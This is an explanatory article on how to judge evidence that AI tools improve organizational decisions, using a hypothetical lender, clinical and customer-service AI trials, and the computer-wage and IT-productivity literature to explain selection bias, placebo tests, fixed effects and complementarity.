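# Evidence standards for claims that AI improves organizational decisions

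## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Economists, statisticians and policy evaluators use evidence standards to judge whether an AI system caused an organization to make better decisions. The organization may be a bank, hospital, school district or ministry, and the decisions are ones its staff make repeatedly, such as whom to lend to, which drug to prescribe or which pupil to tutor. Firms and vendors claim such improvements when they adopt or sell AI systems, and governments rely on these claims when they fund or regulate the systems. Most of the standards predate AI and come from clinical trials, the evaluation of public programs and labor economics. In the 1990s, labor economists disputed whether computers raised the wages of people who used them at work. The difficulty, which also applies to AI, was that people who get a new tool differ from people who do not.

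The claim is usually as short as "the AI improved our decisions." A June 2026 press release from the University of Birmingham made it in the headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and the line below reported no statistically significant difference for patients. The tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, and warns of likely errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Penda clinicians who had used a nearly identical tool, and every respondent agreed that it improved the quality of their care.

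A claim of this kind contains five assertions:

- Staff used the tool.
- Their choices changed.
- The changed choices were better, by some stated goal.
- The tool caused the improvement.
- The organization gained.

A hypothetical lender offers an AI tool to the loan officers who decide on small-business applications. The tool estimates each applicant's risk of default and drafts a recommendation. Some officers adopt it and others do not. After a year, the default rate is 8 percent on the adopters' loans and 12 percent on the non-adopters', and the lender announces that AI has improved its lending. The setting is realistic, since *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) describes a registered trial, planned to run until September 2026, that gives an AI assistant to a random group of a bank's loan officers.

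Login records would show whether the lender's officers used the tool. To learn whether it changed their choices, the lender could ask each officer for a provisional decision before the advice appears. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this method with health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received comments from a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) and revised the plan if they wished. They changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. But the model's recommendations were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the choices of a physician who examined the same patient as toward them. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking out the helpful ones.

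It can be hard to establish whether changed choices are better ones, even with a good experiment. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* includes a hypothetical case similar to the lender's. Grant officers with an AI fraud detector reject 10 percent of about 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5 percent of theirs. The evaluators can't observe which rejections were right, so they look at appeals. Applicants appeal, and win, at the same rate in both groups, and the guidance takes this as a sign that the officers with the detector did not reject more legitimate applicants. But equal rates suggest only that the extra rejections were about as accurate as the usual ones. With 2,000 rejections instead of 1,000, the same success rate means twice as many successful appeals. If 4 percent of rejections are overturned on appeal, the officers wrongly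 rejected at least 80 applicants, compared with at least 40 without the detector.

### Accuracy, speed, decision quality and results

Forecast accuracy is how closely predictions match what happens, and speed is how long a decision takes. Decision quality is how well choices serve a stated goal, judged by their consequences. Organizational results are what the organization exists to produce, such as profit, graduates or recovered patients. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the next.

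The kind of tool affects which kind of improvement a vendor is likely to advertise. A predictive tool outputs a score or category for a defined event, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Generative AI produces new text or other content, such as a draft credit memo, which usually can't be scored against a single right answer.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly a decade of a state system that scores middle-school pupils for their risk of dropping out. The system predicted accurately, as nearly 97 percent of the pupils it labeled low-risk graduated on time, against 70 percent of those it labeled high-risk. To find out whether the high-risk label helped pupils, the researchers compared those near the cut-off score that decides who gets it. They estimated that the label raised on-time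 graduation by 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12 percent. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a forecast improves nothing until somebody acts on it, and according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that picking pupils by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have directed help just as well, so the extra accuracy of individual scores may have had no value for deciding whom to help.

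At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, an AI assistant made customer service agents faster but no better at resolving problems. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* a randomized trial with 5,940 fairly new agents. Access to the assistant, which suggested a diagnosis and a solution, cut the time agents needed to identify the customer's issue by 7.9 percent and the length of the chat by 1.1 percent. Customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before, though they rated the service slightly higher, by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Whether the assistant improved quality therefore depends on whether the stated goal is to satisfy customers or to solve their problems.

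In the trial behind the Birmingham headline, experts rated decisions made with the AI tool more highly, but the trial did not demonstrate a benefit to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 Penda clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, which favors the tool, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect. Because about 98 percent of patients avoided treatment failure in either group, any benefit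 from better decisions would be hard to detect in this outcome.

An AI tool can also improve decisions without benefiting the organization if it costs more than it saves. Suppose the lender's adopters make 10,000 loans a year and the tool prevents 100 defaults that would have cost $5,000 each. If licenses, training and extra reading time cost $600,000, the lender loses $100,000 even though its officers decide better.

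### The counterfactual and selection bias

How many defaults the tool really prevented is a question about the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same organization or decision without the AI. The standard notation makes the problem exact. Let D = 1 for officers who adopted the tool and D = 0 for those who did not. Each officer has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the default rate on the officer's loans with the tool, and Y(0), the rate on that officer's loans without it. The lender observes Y(1) for adopters and Y(0) for non-adopters, and never both for one officer in the same year. Writing E for an average and the vertical bar for "among", the lender's announcement rests on this gap:

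E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

The missing number is E[Y(0) | D = 1], the default rate the adopters would have had without the tool. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged, and the terms then fall into two brackets:

observed gap = {E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]}

observed gap = effect on adopters + selection bias

The observed difference in outcomes between adopters and non-adopters equals the tool's effect on adopters plus selection bias. The effect is the difference between adopters' outcomes with the tool and what those outcomes would have been without it. Selection bias is the difference between adopters' and non-adopters' outcomes if nobody had the tool. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) derives this identity.

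Suppose the adopters' loans would have defaulted at 9 percent without AI. Then the tool lowered their default rate by 1 point, to 8 percent. The other 3 points of the 4-point gap between adopters and non-adopters, whose loans defaulted at 12 percent, would have existed without the tool, perhaps because careful officers, or officers with safe clients, were more likely to sign up.

With data on a million loans, we could estimate the 8 and the 12 to several decimals, but the 9 would be as unknown as before. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and data scientists at large technology companies, makes the general point that even with millions of data points, an observational estimate is credible only under assumptions that connect the data to the counterfactual.

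Selection can also make the tool look less effective than it is. At Alibaba, agents with lower customer ratings, shorter tenure and longer chats tended to use the assistant more. If the adopters at the lender had been weak officers, and AI had cut the default rate on their loans from 13 percent to 12, their rate would have equaled the non-adopters' 12 percent and the comparison would have shown no benefit.

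The algebra also requires that one officer's use of the tool not affect other officers' loans. If adopters turn away risky applicants who then apply to non-adopters, the tool has caused part of the non-adopters' 12 percent.

### What stands in for the counterfactual

Since nobody can observe the 9 percent, every study puts something in its place.

- A randomized trial lets chance decide which officers get the tool. Officers without it stand in for the counterfactual, because the groups then differ on average only in the tool and the expected selection bias is zero.
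- Difference-in-differences takes the change over time among officers who got the tool and subtracts the change among those who did not. The stand-in is the adopters' own earlier default rate, shifted by as much as the other group's rate shifted, and it holds only if the two would have moved in parallel.
- An instrumental variable is something that shifts adoption but affects the outcome in no other way; *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* uses banks' proximity to AI vendors. Banks farther from vendors help to show what nearer ones would have done with less AI, unless location affects lending by some other route, such as a stronger local economy.
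- A before-and-after comparison sets the adopters' default rate this year against last year's. Last year stands in for the counterfactual, so a recovering economy or a stricter credit policy counts as an effect of AI.

The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a guide for officials, rates random allocation and well-founded difference-in-differences as strong designs. It rates before-and-after comparisons as weak and advises against reporting them as impact evaluations unless there is a strong reason to rule out other influences.

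In the Alibaba data, the before-and-after change was too large for one measure and too small for another. Among agents who received the assistant, average chat time fell from 534 to 508 seconds, or 5 percent, while the estimate that used the control group was 1.1 percent. The time to identify an issue fell by 6 percent, while the estimated effect was 7.9 percent. The comparison is rough because the raw means and the estimates average over agents differently, but an analyst with only the raw means could not have known which change was too large and which was too small.

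### Construct, internal and external validity

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who have experience of experiments on AI and human performance. It groups the ways such studies can go wrong under three established terms. Construct validity is the extent to which a study's treatments, measures, settings and participants correspond to the ideas they represent. Internal validity is the extent to which the assumptions behind a causal estimate hold within the study. External validity is whether a result found in one place, at one time and with one model holds in others.

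The lender's 3 points of selection bias are a failure of internal validity. External validity would be in doubt if a recession began or the vendor replaced the model behind the tool. Construct validity is the easiest to overlook, because a default rate looks like a measure of good lending. But an officer can bring defaults to zero by refusing everyone, and the lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid (the problem of selective labels).

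In Kano, the result depended on the measure. Academic physicians who read the written notes, without knowing which plans had AI help, rated the assisted plans more favorably. Physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia showed no significant rise in the cases detected. Someone reading the notes can check whether a plan fits what the health worker wrote down, but can't see what the worker failed to notice. The expert ratings in the Penda trial also came from reviews of records and may share this weakness, so the finding of "improved clinician decisions" is less certain than the odds ratios suggest.

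### Supporting a claim and refuting it

The lender needs evidence for all five assertions to support the full claim. An opponent needs to refute only one, but a study that failed to find an effect is not enough to do that. For example, the Wisconsin estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its interval also includes a 12 percent rise in graduation. The Penda trial gives a more informative interval, from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a smaller one remains possible. This is enough evidence to reject a vendor's promise of 30 fewer failures per 1,000, but not a promise of five fewer.

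Refuting the claim therefore requires first defining the smallest effect that would matter. With costs of $600,000 and a loss of $5,000 per default, the lender breaks even if the tool prevents 120 defaults in 10,000 loans, or 1.2 percentage points. If a randomized trial estimates an effect of exactly zero, with n loans in each group and default rates near 9 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.09 × 0.91 / n) to either side. At 1,600 loans per group that is 2 points, so the result is compatible with a tool that does nothing, pays for itself or does harm. Shrinking the margin to half a point, which would rule out the break-even effect, requires about 25,000 loans per group, and more if loans made by the same officer tend to succeed or fail together. Rarer outcomes require even larger samples. Simulations after the Penda trial indicated that detecting modest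 differences in events such as hospitalization and death would take more than 100,000 patients.

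## Ruling out selection: the lesson of computers, wages and pencils

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to compare users of a tool with non-users who resemble them. The lender could compare adopters with non-adopters who have the same experience, training and kind of client, hoping that the non-adopters' default rate comes close to the unobservable 9 percent. Labor economists made the same kind of comparison for office computers in the 1990s. The dispute that followed produced several ways to check whether such a comparison has removed the bias.

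### The premium for using a computer

Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, asked whether American workers earned more because they used a computer at work. His main source was the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, whose interviewers asked about computer use in October 1984 and October 1989. For the roughly 13,000 workers in each year who also reported their earnings, he estimated this equation:

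ln W = Xβ + αC + ε

W is the hourly wage, C is 1 if the worker uses a computer at work and 0 otherwise, X is a list of other characteristics, and ε is everything else that affects wages. The coefficient α is the computer premium in logarithms, and e^α − 1 converts it to a percentage.

In 1989, computer users earned 38 percent more than non-users. Holding constant education, experience, sex, race, marital status, region, union membership and a few other traits cut the gap to about 21 percent. Adding controls for 44 occupations reduced it to 13.9 percent, and adding 48 industries reduced it to 11.4 percent. Krueger doubted that he should control for occupation, because computer skills may be what gets a worker into a better-paid occupation, and the control would then remove part of the effect. He put the wage premium at 10 to 15 percent.

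Krueger checked whether employers might be giving computers to people who would have earned more anyway. If computer use only marked able people, using one at home should predict wages as well as using one at work. But people who used a computer only at work earned about 18 percent more than people who used none, compared with 7 percent for those who used one only at home. Among secretaries alone, computer users earned about 9 percent more. In a separate survey of young high school graduates, adding test scores and school grades barely changed the wage premium for computer use. The premium also did not fall between 1984 and 1989, even though the share of workers with computers grew by half, which should have brought in less exceptional workers.

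He tentatively concluded that computer use caused the wage premium by making workers more productive, which employers paid for. Because educated workers used computers more, his estimates also implied that computers accounted for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education over those five years.

### The pencil test

DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis with other office equipment. They used three West German surveys, from 1979, 1985/86 and 1991/92, each covering nearly 30,000 workers and listing the tools they used. The computer premium was similar to the American one. They then replaced the computer variable with one for calculators, telephones, pens and pencils, or sitting down at work, and kept the standard controls. The table gives the 1985/86 wage gaps, converted to percentages.

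| Tool or position | Standard controls | With detailed occupation | All five office variables together, standard controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 17 | 8 | 11 |
| Calculator | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Telephone | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen or pencil | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Sitting at work | 11 | 4 | 5 |

In the 1979 survey, the wage premium for using pencils was 13 percent, slightly larger than the one for using computers. Workers who used hammers, screwdrivers and other hand tools earned about 8 to 11 percent less than those who did not.

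Almost anyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for that skill. Pencil users earned more because they tended to hold office jobs, which pay better, and perhaps because they had skills that the surveys did not measure. DiNardo and Pischke imagined a research assistant who mistakenly hands over the variable for pencil use instead of the one for computer use, and doubted that the researcher could tell from the wage regressions.

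In a placebo test like this one, the researcher applies the study's method to something whose true effect is almost certainly zero. Since the observed gap equals the effect plus selection bias, a 12 percent pencil premium must be nearly all bias. The standard controls had therefore failed to make office workers and other workers comparable.

The pencil test also weakens one of Krueger's checks. He had found that controlling for test scores and grades did not change the computer premium, which seemed to rule out ability as the explanation. But when DiNardo and Pischke added grades and father's occupation to a pencil regression for 1979, the coefficient fell only from 0.106 to 0.096. Because these controls barely reduced the spurious pencil premium, similar controls can't show that the computer premium is genuine.

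The 1979 survey also covered people who had computer skills but no computer at work, who made up nearly 10 percent of all workers. When the regression included both variables, computer knowledge was associated with 13 percent higher wages and computer use with only 4 percent. After controls for occupation, the figure for use was about zero. An employer might pay for a scarce skill that a job does not need, to keep the worker from leaving, but only if the worker is valuable in that job for some other reason. DiNardo and Pischke suspected that people who had learned computing by 1979 were unusually enterprising. But the evidence is mixed, because among the young American graduates computer use predicted wages but computer knowledge did not.

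The placebo test does not prove that computers had no effect on wages. The computer premium also combines an effect and a bias, but the bias may differ in size from the one for pencils because employers hand out computers more selectively. We therefore can't subtract 12 from 17 and attribute the remaining 5 percent to computers. When all five office variables were included in one regression, the computer premium was still the largest, and DiNardo and Pischke accepted that some workers may have gained. Their result discredits the design, so estimating the size of the effect requires other evidence.

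### Later estimates

Handel, in *Computers and the Wage Structure*, found a pattern like the German pencil result in a 1991 US survey that covered eight tasks, although DiNardo and Pischke found a premium of only about 2 percent for calculators among the young American graduates. In that survey, people who used a computer every day earned 26 percent more than those who never did, and the equivalent gap for reading or using letters was 30 percent. After Handel controlled for the other seven tasks, occupation, industry, training and several other factors, the premium for any computer use dropped from 24 percent to 7 percent. Some of that drop may be overcorrection, since using a computer may lead a worker to write more reports.

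Handel also questioned whether the original premium was plausible. Krueger's 1989 coefficients were 0.188 for using a computer and 0.075 for a year of education. By those estimates, learning to use a computer at work, which Handel suspected took most people a few weeks, was worth more than two years of school. Students would have had good reason to leave college for short computing courses, but Handel saw no evidence that they were doing so.

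*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) defended the computer premium with a newer wave of the German survey, from 1998/99. With controls for personal characteristics and for the tasks in each job, pencil users no longer earned significantly more than non-users, while computer users earned 13 percent more. Adding controls for company and occupation reduced the computer premium to 8 percent. Spitz-Oener tentatively attributed the premium to computers changing what people did at work. In occupations where computer use grew faster, work shifted from routine tasks toward analysis and dealing with people, which paid better. Work shifted from dealing with people toward routine mental tasks in occupations where pencil use grew faster.

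The change in tasks is a reason to think that computers, unlike pencils, affected productivity. The disappearance of the pencil premium is weaker evidence, because a placebo can reveal selection only while the same kinds of people use it as use the tool under study. By 1998/99, 92 percent of her sample used a pencil, and typical pencil users included mechanics, masons and nurses, so pencil use no longer distinguished office workers from others. People who sat at work or used a calculator still earned significantly more.

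Other economists followed the same workers over time. Their main method, fixed effects, adds two terms to Krueger's equation:

ln W = Xβ + αC + a + f + ε

Here a stands for everything about the worker that stays constant, such as talent, and f for everything constant about the workplace, such as generous pay. Comparing the same worker in two different years cancels a, even if no one can measure it. If the worker stayed with the same employer, f cancels too.

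These corrections shrank the premium considerably. DiNardo and Pischke report that in a French panel it fell from 7 percent to less than 1 percent. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited, Again* applies a related statistical model to North American data that link employees to their employers. It estimates a premium of almost 4 percent, which more than doubles if the correction for either workers or workplaces is omitted. In *Which Job Skills Are Complementary To IT Adoption And Use?*, Pabilonia and Zoghi (2013) report that the studies using panels or instrumental variables found a return below 4 percent, or none, for the average worker.

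An average effect near zero can hide large gains for some people. Dolton and Makepeace (2004), in *Computer Use and Earnings in Britain*, also got small or insignificant estimates from standard fixed effects, but the results changed considerably once they let the effect differ between individuals. They concluded that some British workers earned a substantial wage premium for using computers.

Fixed effects also have weaknesses. The estimate comes only from people who start or stop using the tool, and as Spitz-Oener points out, it will be too low if employers are reluctant to cut the wages of those who stop. The method also fails if the reward for an unmeasured trait changes over time. Krueger had found that wages grew faster in occupations where computer use grew faster, a comparison that removes the effect of anything constant about an occupation. DiNardo and Pischke reproduced the result,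 with a coefficient of 0.095. When they controlled for each occupation's average education in 1984, the coefficient became −0.048 and was no longer significant. Skilled occupations had gained both computers and pay, and their pay may have risen for reasons other than computers.

### A lottery for computers

In *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings*, Fairlie and Bahr (2018) assigned computers at random. Random assignment removes selection bias on average, provided that people accept their assignment. Some software developers now refuse to if it means working without AI. In 2006, 286 new students on financial aid at a community college in northern California entered a lottery for refurbished home computers, and 141 won one. About two years later, two-thirds of the winners who answered a survey rated their computer skills as very good or excellent, compared with half of the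 others.

State records covered the students' earnings for the next seven years. The winners earned $254 less per quarter than the other students, who averaged $2,808. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was −$937 to $429. This is an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered a tool, whether or not people use it. Some winners never collected their computers, and some of the other students bought their own, so the effect of having a computer could be larger, whether positive or negative.

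When Fairlie and Bahr analyzed ordinary survey data, they found that people with home computers earned significantly more, and the gap was large. They took the contrast with the lottery result as a warning about selection bias in studies without random assignment. But the upper end of the lottery estimate's interval is a gain of 15 percent, so the lottery does not rule out an effect as large as the one Krueger estimated. The lottery also tested a different treatment, since the students owned computers at home, while Krueger's workers used them on the job.

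### Checks to demand of an AI study

A comparison of AI users with non-users can go wrong in the same ways. This is true of companies as well as people, since executive surveys show that more productive firms use more AI. A reader can ask for four checks.

A pencil test for AI needs a placebo tool, one that appeals to the same people but can't affect the outcome. Suppose the lender also introduced an optional app for filing travel expenses. The analyst would repeat the AI comparison with the same controls, but with app users in place of AI users. If loans by officers who use the app default 3 points less often than loans by officers who don't, the app can't have caused that gap, and the 4-point gap for the AI tool is weak evidence that AI reduced defaults. A gap of zero would be reassuring only if AI adopters were also much more likely to use the app. A better spreadsheet or a credit database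 wouldn't work as a placebo, because either could improve lending decisions. In a comparison of companies, the placebo might be new payroll software.

**Outcomes before adoption.** The analyst can compare the same officers on loans they made before the tool existed. If the future adopters' loans defaulted at 9 percent and the others' at 12 percent, 3 points of the later gap existed before the tool did. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as it did at Alibaba. Equal outcomes beforehand don't rule out selection, because the adopters may already have been improving faster.

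Fixed effects would remove stable differences in care or skill between officers and in local economies between branches. They would not help if officers tended to adopt the tool just as they moved to safer clients. The analyst also needs to know when each officer started using the tool, which the lender's login records would show. The French and British computer panels lacked direct data on computer use in their first years, so the researchers had to infer it.

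**The size of an omitted factor.** No list of controls is complete, but we can calculate how strong a missing one would have to be. Suppose some officers are careful and others are not, and nobody has recorded which. The bias from leaving this out is

bias = (difference that care makes to the default rate) × (share of careful officers among adopters − share among non-adopters)

If careful officers' loans default 6 points less often, and 80 percent of adopters are careful but only 30 percent of non-adopters, the bias is 6 × 0.5 = 3 points. The lender needs an effect of 1.2 points to break even, so if the measured gap is 4 points, a bias of more than 2.8 points is enough to make the tool a loss. That takes a difference in shares of 47 percentage points, while explaining the whole gap would take 67, which may seem implausible. The analyst can compare the 47-point figure with differences in traits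 the lender records. If 70 percent of adopters have more than ten years' experience and only 25 percent of non-adopters do, a similar difference in care is easy to believe.

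## Separating the technology from the changes made with it

While labor economists argued about wages, others argued about whether computers raised the output of firms and whole economies. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and this mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. Triplett (1998) reviewed the usual explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. One was that computers made up only a small share of the economy's capital, so even a high return on them would barely change the national totals.

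Data on individual firms avoid part of the problem. A firm that uses computers to offer more variety or faster delivery can sell more, and its accounts record the gain even if national statistics miss it. But firms that bought computers often retrained staff and reorganized work at the same time, so a rise in output in firm-level studies could come from the computers, the reorganization or the combination. The same difficulty applies to AI.

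### Returns that looked too large

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Computing Productivity*, studied about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They started from a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs:

Q = A × K^β₁ × L^β₂ × C^β₃

Q is value added (roughly, sales minus purchased materials), K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, L is labor and C is computer capital. A is productivity, meaning whatever lets one firm produce more than another from the same inputs. The exponent β₃ is the output elasticity of computers. If it is 0.01, a firm with 10 percent more computer capital produces about 0.1 percent more.

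Taking logarithms, written in lower case, and subtracting each firm's figures for an earlier year gives

Δq = Δa + β₁Δk + β₂Δl + β₃Δc

where Δ means "change in". As with fixed effects, anything constant about the firm drops out.

The benchmark for the elasticity β₃ is the annual cost of computers as a share of value added, which averaged about 1 percent. The elasticity divided by this share is the extra output from one more dollar of computers. At an elasticity of 0.01, a dollar brings in a dollar, which is a normal return. At 0.04 it brings in four dollars, which is puzzling because one would expect firms to have kept buying computers until the excess return disappeared.

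The estimated elasticity was about 0.01 over one year, 0.024 over five years and 0.028 over seven years. A second method, which drops labor from the equation because firms may hire in response to higher output, gave a seven-year estimate of 0.044. The rise was uneven, since the basic estimate for three-year changes was close to zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for the basic seven-year estimate runs from about zero to 0.06. The version that Brynjolfsson and Hitt published in 2003 under the same title covers 527 firms and reports normal returns over one year and contributions up to five times greater over five to seven years.

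Brynjolfsson and Hitt's preferred explanation is hidden investment in organization. Firms spend money on redesigning jobs, training staff and changing procedures, and little of this spending appears in K or C. Suppose this organizational capital has its own elasticity, β₄, and grows by δ percent whenever computer capital grows by 1 percent. A regression that leaves it out then estimates the elasticity of computers as

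β₃ + β₄δ

If reorganization takes years, δ is near zero over one year and larger over seven. If β₃ is 0.01 and β₄ is 0.05, for example, a rise in δ from 0 to 0.6 would raise the estimate from 0.01 to 0.04. Productivity may appear to fall while the firm is still reorganizing, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt also considered simpler explanations. Random errors in the computer data would lower the short-run estimates most and so produce a similar rise, but then the true elasticity would be at least as high as the long-run estimates. Uncounted computers and support staff explain some of the excess return, but after a rough correction for them, an extra dollar of computers still returned about $1.80 in the long run. For returns to be normal, firms would also have needed about $6.50 of uncounted software and similar items for each measured dollar of computers,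 which the economists found implausible. But by the same arithmetic, organizational investment would also have to be very large if it earned an ordinary return.

The other reading is that better firms bought more computers. Comparing a firm with its own past does not rule this out. If management improves every year, output and computer purchases may both rise, and the connection between them may be clearer over seven years than over one. The formula β₃ + β₄δ also covers this case, but here the omitted factor would have raised output even without computers. Innovative firms might also be expected to spend more on research, but research spending did not show the same rising pattern, which counts somewhat against this reading. Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledged that successful firms may grow faster and buy more computers for unrelated reasons, and that this is very hard to test.

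Canadian data give the second reading some support. Dostie and Jayaraman (2010), in *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, followed about 6,500 workplaces between 1999 and 2004. In an ordinary regression, computer users appeared to be 37 to 47 percent more productive than other workers. When the analysis used year-to-year changes within each workplace, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dostie and Jayaraman inferred that workplaces that were more productive for other reasons also had more computer users. However, one-year changes would miss the gains at issue here, which take several years to appear.

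### Complementarity and the attribution problem

The hidden-investment reading treats computers and reorganization as complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that also has the other. Let f(a, r) be the firm's result, where a is 1 if it adopts AI and r is 1 if it reorganizes, and each is 0 otherwise. The two changes are complements if

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) > 0

An equivalent condition is f(1,1) − f(0,1) > f(1,0) − f(0,0), which means that AI adds more in a reorganized firm than in one that has not reorganized.

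Suppose the hypothetical lender sends every loan to a committee that meets once a week. With AI alone, the officers prepare their recommendations sooner, but the applications still wait for the committee. The lender could also let officers approve small loans themselves. Without AI, this saves time, but the officers misjudge some risks that the committee would have caught. With both changes, officers decide quickly and have a risk estimate to consult. The table gives an index of annual profit in each case.

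| | Committee decides | Officers decide small loans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 102 |
| AI | 101 | 109 |

The interaction is 109 − 101 − 102 + 100 = 6, so the two changes are complements.

If the lender makes both changes, its profit rises by 9 points, from 100 to 109. The AI vendor can claim 7 of those points, since profit would have reached only 102 with the reorganization alone. The consultant who designed the new approval rules can claim 8, since profit would have reached only 101 with AI alone. Both calculations are correct, but the claims add up to 15 points, which is more than the total gain.

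There is no unique way to divide the 9 points between AI and the reorganization. AI alone adds 1 point, reorganization alone adds 2, and the other 6 come only from doing both. Under the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing joint gains, the 6 are split equally and AI's share is 4. This is a reasonable way to divide a bonus between two departments, but none of the lender's options would change its profit by 4 points.

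The useful number depends on the decision somebody has to make:

- A lender that will keep its committee should expect 1 point from buying AI.
- A lender that has already reorganized should expect 7.
- A lender choosing between the whole package and no change should expect 9.

For a government that wants to subsidize AI licenses, the answer also depends on how lenders would respond. If the subsidy goes to lenders that have made neither change, and it leads a quarter of them to adopt AI and reorganize and the rest only to adopt AI, the average gain is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3 points. Helping lenders that already have AI to reorganize would raise their profit by 8 points each, which may be a better use of the money, depending on what each program costs.

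The test for complementarity also depends on the unit of measurement. If AI always raises profit by 10 percent and reorganization always raises it by 20 percent, a lender whose profit starts at 100 reaches 110 with AI, 120 with reorganization and 132 with both. The interaction is 2 in index points but zero in logarithms. The figures in the table pass the test on either scale, but in a less clear case an analyst could get the preferred answer by choosing the scale after seeing the results.

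### Firms that get more from computers

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) studied whether decentralized work and skilled staff complement computers. Their organizational measure combined three questions on teamwork, two on who decides the pace and methods of work, and one on employee involvement. According to Dostie and Jayaraman, the main estimates covered 250 firms and were more about demand for skilled labor than about productivity. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, cite the study as evidence that internal organization and skills are important to getting significant returns from information technology (IT). This is plausibly because computers give staff more information, which is more useful if they have the skill to interpret it and the authority to act on it. For example, the lender's officers have little use for a better risk estimate while a committee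 makes every decision.

Bloom and colleagues' study used differences in ownership. After 1995, productivity growth sped up in the United States but not in Europe, and much of the gap came from industries that use IT heavily, such as retail and wholesale. Firms in both places could buy IT at similar prices, so American firms might have benefited from their surroundings, such as a larger market or lighter regulation, or from how they managed people. To separate these explanations, the researchers studied American-owned establishments in the United Kingdom, which combine American management with British surroundings.

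In Bloom and colleagues' production function, the exponent on IT capital is α + σO, where O stands for management practices. A positive σ means that the same percentage increase in IT raises output by a larger percentage where O is higher. Their British data had no measure of O, so they compared establishments by the owner's nationality. In industries that used IT heavily, and with fixed effects for each establishment, 10 percent more IT capital was associated with about 0.5 percent more output per worker in American-owned establishments, compared with about 0.1 percent in British-owned and other foreign-owned ones. They calculated that a difference of this size could account for about half of the American lead in productivity growth.

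Several checks resemble the pencil test. American-owned establishments did not get statistically significantly more out of materials or ordinary capital, as they should have if they were simply better at everything. They also had no significant advantage in industries that used less IT. Multinationals from outside Europe and the United States did not share the American advantage, so distance from home does not explain it.

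American firms might still have bought British establishments that already used IT well. To check this, Bloom and colleagues studied takeovers of establishments in the IT-heavy industries, using data from one to three years before and after each takeover. Their coefficients imply the following output elasticities of IT.

| New owner | Before takeover | After takeover |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.026 | 0.083 |
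| Other foreign | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| British | 0.094 | 0.029 |

Before the takeovers, the establishments that American firms later bought showed no sign of getting more from IT than the others. Afterwards they got more from it, but the advantage was significant only in the second and third years, which is consistent with reorganization taking time.

This comparison is stronger than a cross-section because it shows how establishments performed before the American owners took over. Including establishments with other new owners also helps account for the disruption that any takeover brings.

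The evidence is thin, however. Only 261 observations come from before the takeovers. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between American and British buyers' targets at that stage runs from about −0.21 to 0.08, a range that includes the American advantage of 0.054 that appeared later. The data therefore can't rule out that American firms chose targets that already used IT well. The change in the American-British difference after takeover is significant only at the 10 percent level. A new owner may also bring suppliers, products or a brand, in addition to a different style of management.

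To measure management directly, the researchers arranged interviews with managers at firms in seven European countries. The interviewers scored each firm on how it hired, promoted and rewarded people and how it dealt with poor performers, without telling the managers about the scoring. American firms scored higher, and these practices accounted for most of their advantage in using IT. This supports the management explanation more directly than ownership does, but the firms chose their own practices, so an unmeasured trait could still explain both the practices and the returns.

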